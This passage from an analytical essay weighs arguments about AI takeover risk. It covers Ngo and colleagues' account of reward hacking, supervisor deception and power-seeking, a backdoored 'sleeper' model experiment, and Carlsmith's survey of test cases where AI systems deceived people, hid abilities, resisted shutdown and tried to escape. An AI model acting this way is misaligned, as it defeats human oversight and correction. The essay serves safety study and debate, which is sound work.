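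They answer that prediction is a short-term goal, and that the part in question would have no reason to believe its choices affect the outside world. It could model those choices as affecting only the calculation that produces the next prediction, or as also affecting a physical computer on Earth and, through it, everything else. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effects until it is finished. The first model is much simpler, so the part would use it and never look for a way to affect the outside world.

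One objection is that a system that predicts people must know a lot about Earth, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter reply that this knowledge covers only the choices the system actually makes. To plan, the system would also have to represent what would happen if it chose differently, and connecting those imagined choices to one particular machine on Earth makes the model more complicated.

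Paul Christiano suggested a stranger possibility in 2016, though he thinks only that it might be correct. A very thorough predictor might consider the hypothesis that intelligent beings in some simulated universe are broadcasting the data it receives and plan to insert harmful "mistakes" when it suits them. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to pick at random which world to copy and where in that world to collect the data, so it is simpler to suppose that the data comes from a randomly chosen world with no beings involved. They add that if the explanation with the beings were better, we should believe it about our own lives too.

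These replies seem strong against the two stories they address. But the basic argument is narrower than the title suggests. It concerns extinction, and people have often wanted to rule others without wanting to kill everyone. Shulman's emulated workers were perfect copies of people, yet he could imagine a ruler using them to enforce a permanent dictatorship. An imitator with far more power than anyone has ever had would also face a situation with no human behaviour to copy.

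The argument applies least well to systems that developers go on to train with rewards, as they do with leading language models. The developers then train the system to give the response that scores best rather than the most likely human response, and a high score can come from behaviour that no person has shown.

### The argument restated for trained systems

Ngo and colleagues start from this combination. They assume that developers first train a large network to predict text and perhaps other data, then train it further with rewards based on human feedback, on a wide range of computer tasks. For simplicity, they also assume that training stops before people start to use the system. Their argument then goes as follows:

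1. **People reward what looks good to them.** Researchers once used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to move between the camera and the ball, so that it looked as if it were holding it.
2. **The system learns how its supervisors judge it.** It can then exploit their mistakes only where it expects to get away with it. Punishing the mistakes that people notice may teach it to make less noticeable ones.
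3. **It learns goals that extend beyond its training.** For example, a model trained to follow instructions in English also followed them in French.
4. **Some of these goals conflict with what people want.** If supervisors repeatedly reward convincing falsehoods, the system may learn to be convincing and not truthful. It may come to care about the recorded score itself. Or it may pick up something that merely tended to accompany reward, such as gaining resources.
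5. **It seeks power in order to achieve them,** behaves well while people could still change it, and stops once they can't.

In this version, nobody writes the system's final goals. The system may have many goals, including good ones, and it may be impossible for anyone to locate them. Three of the six claims are therefore absent, and so is literalism, because the system may understand its developers perfectly well. The third stage still relies on something close to coherence, since it requires a system that consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. Ngo and colleagues don't claim that current systems do this reliably, but they expect it to become more common because planning is useful and developers will build systems capable of it.

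The French example is an odd one for a warning, since the developers would have wanted the model to follow instructions in another language. It does show that a trained tendency can extend well beyond the examples that produced it, but not whether a harmful tendency would extend as far. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment that bears on whether a harmful tendency could last. Researchers trained language models to behave well in training and badly once the date in their input showed that they were in use. In the largest models, this behavior often survived later safety training. The result supports the claim that training can fail to remove a bad tendency, but the researchers had created this one deliberately.

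### Carlsmith's objection

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange motives that nobody intended, and they conclude that powerful AI would be fatal. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote his reply to their book shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, also expects strange motives but doubts that the conclusion follows.

He accepts that if a machine pursued slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force, the result would probably be worthless to people. So he wants developers to instead build machines that follow instructions and refuse any option that involves escaping human control. The machine would refuse because of the action itself, just as an honest person refuses to steal without stopping to calculate whether the theft would make the world better.

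Carlsmith argues that a motive of this sort can tolerate more error. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, and these are easy to find if someone looks for them. The classifiers can still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike their training data. Similarly, a machine's reasons for refusing to seize control could be quite unlike a person's, as long as it refuses in every dangerous situation it actually meets.

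LeCun's penalty for the coffee robot is a number, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. A refusal to interfere with the switch would rule out any plan that does so before the robot compared any numbers, so even ten years of coffee would make no difference. But the robot must still recognise that a locked door counts as interference. Carlsmith admits that a machine with some long-term goals might find a route that its refusals don't cover, and that strange motives make it harder for people to predict where the gaps are. His machine needs to recognise forbidden actions, which is probably easier than having the perfect values that Yudkowsky and Soares require, but a mistake could be just as serious.

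He also gives a reason to think the motives may be less strange than the comparison with evolution would imply. Natural selection couldn't have made people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept of a gene. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start to shape their behaviour with rewards. He grants that a model can have a concept without being motivated by it, but thinks that learning it so early makes the motive more likely.

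Carlsmith's review of recent misbehaviour is useful here because he sorts it by apparent motive. By the time he wrote, AI systems in tests had deceived people, hidden their abilities, resisted shutdown and tried to get out of the environments that confined them. In most of these cases, he thinks, the system was doing one of the following:

- pursuing a goal that people can easily recognise, such as being helpful or avoiding harm, or one that its instructions had suggested
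- acting out one of several human-like characters
- trying to finish the task it had been given
- possibly, seeking power or survival for its own sake, after learning to seek them as a means

He had not seen an especially worrying case of a system escaping control to pursue a strange long-term goal, though he warned that this "could change fast".

The cases support step 3, since systems resisted shutdown without anyone having programmed them to. They count against singleness, because being helpful, avoiding harm and finishing a task can conflict. They give less support to the version of step 2 in which training produces alien goals, since most of the apparent motives were familiar. Where a system took drastic steps to finish an assigned task, people had given it the goal in ordinary language, and the problem was how far the system went to achieve it.

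The same behaviour can fit several of these motives, so sorting it is partly a matter of judgment. Carlsmith also complains that people who worry about AI often count bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. He is right that both should count. But ordinary good behaviour is weaker evidence about what a machine would do if it knew it could take control, because people have rarely watched these systems face that choice. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human machines with strange motives to turn down the chance to take control.
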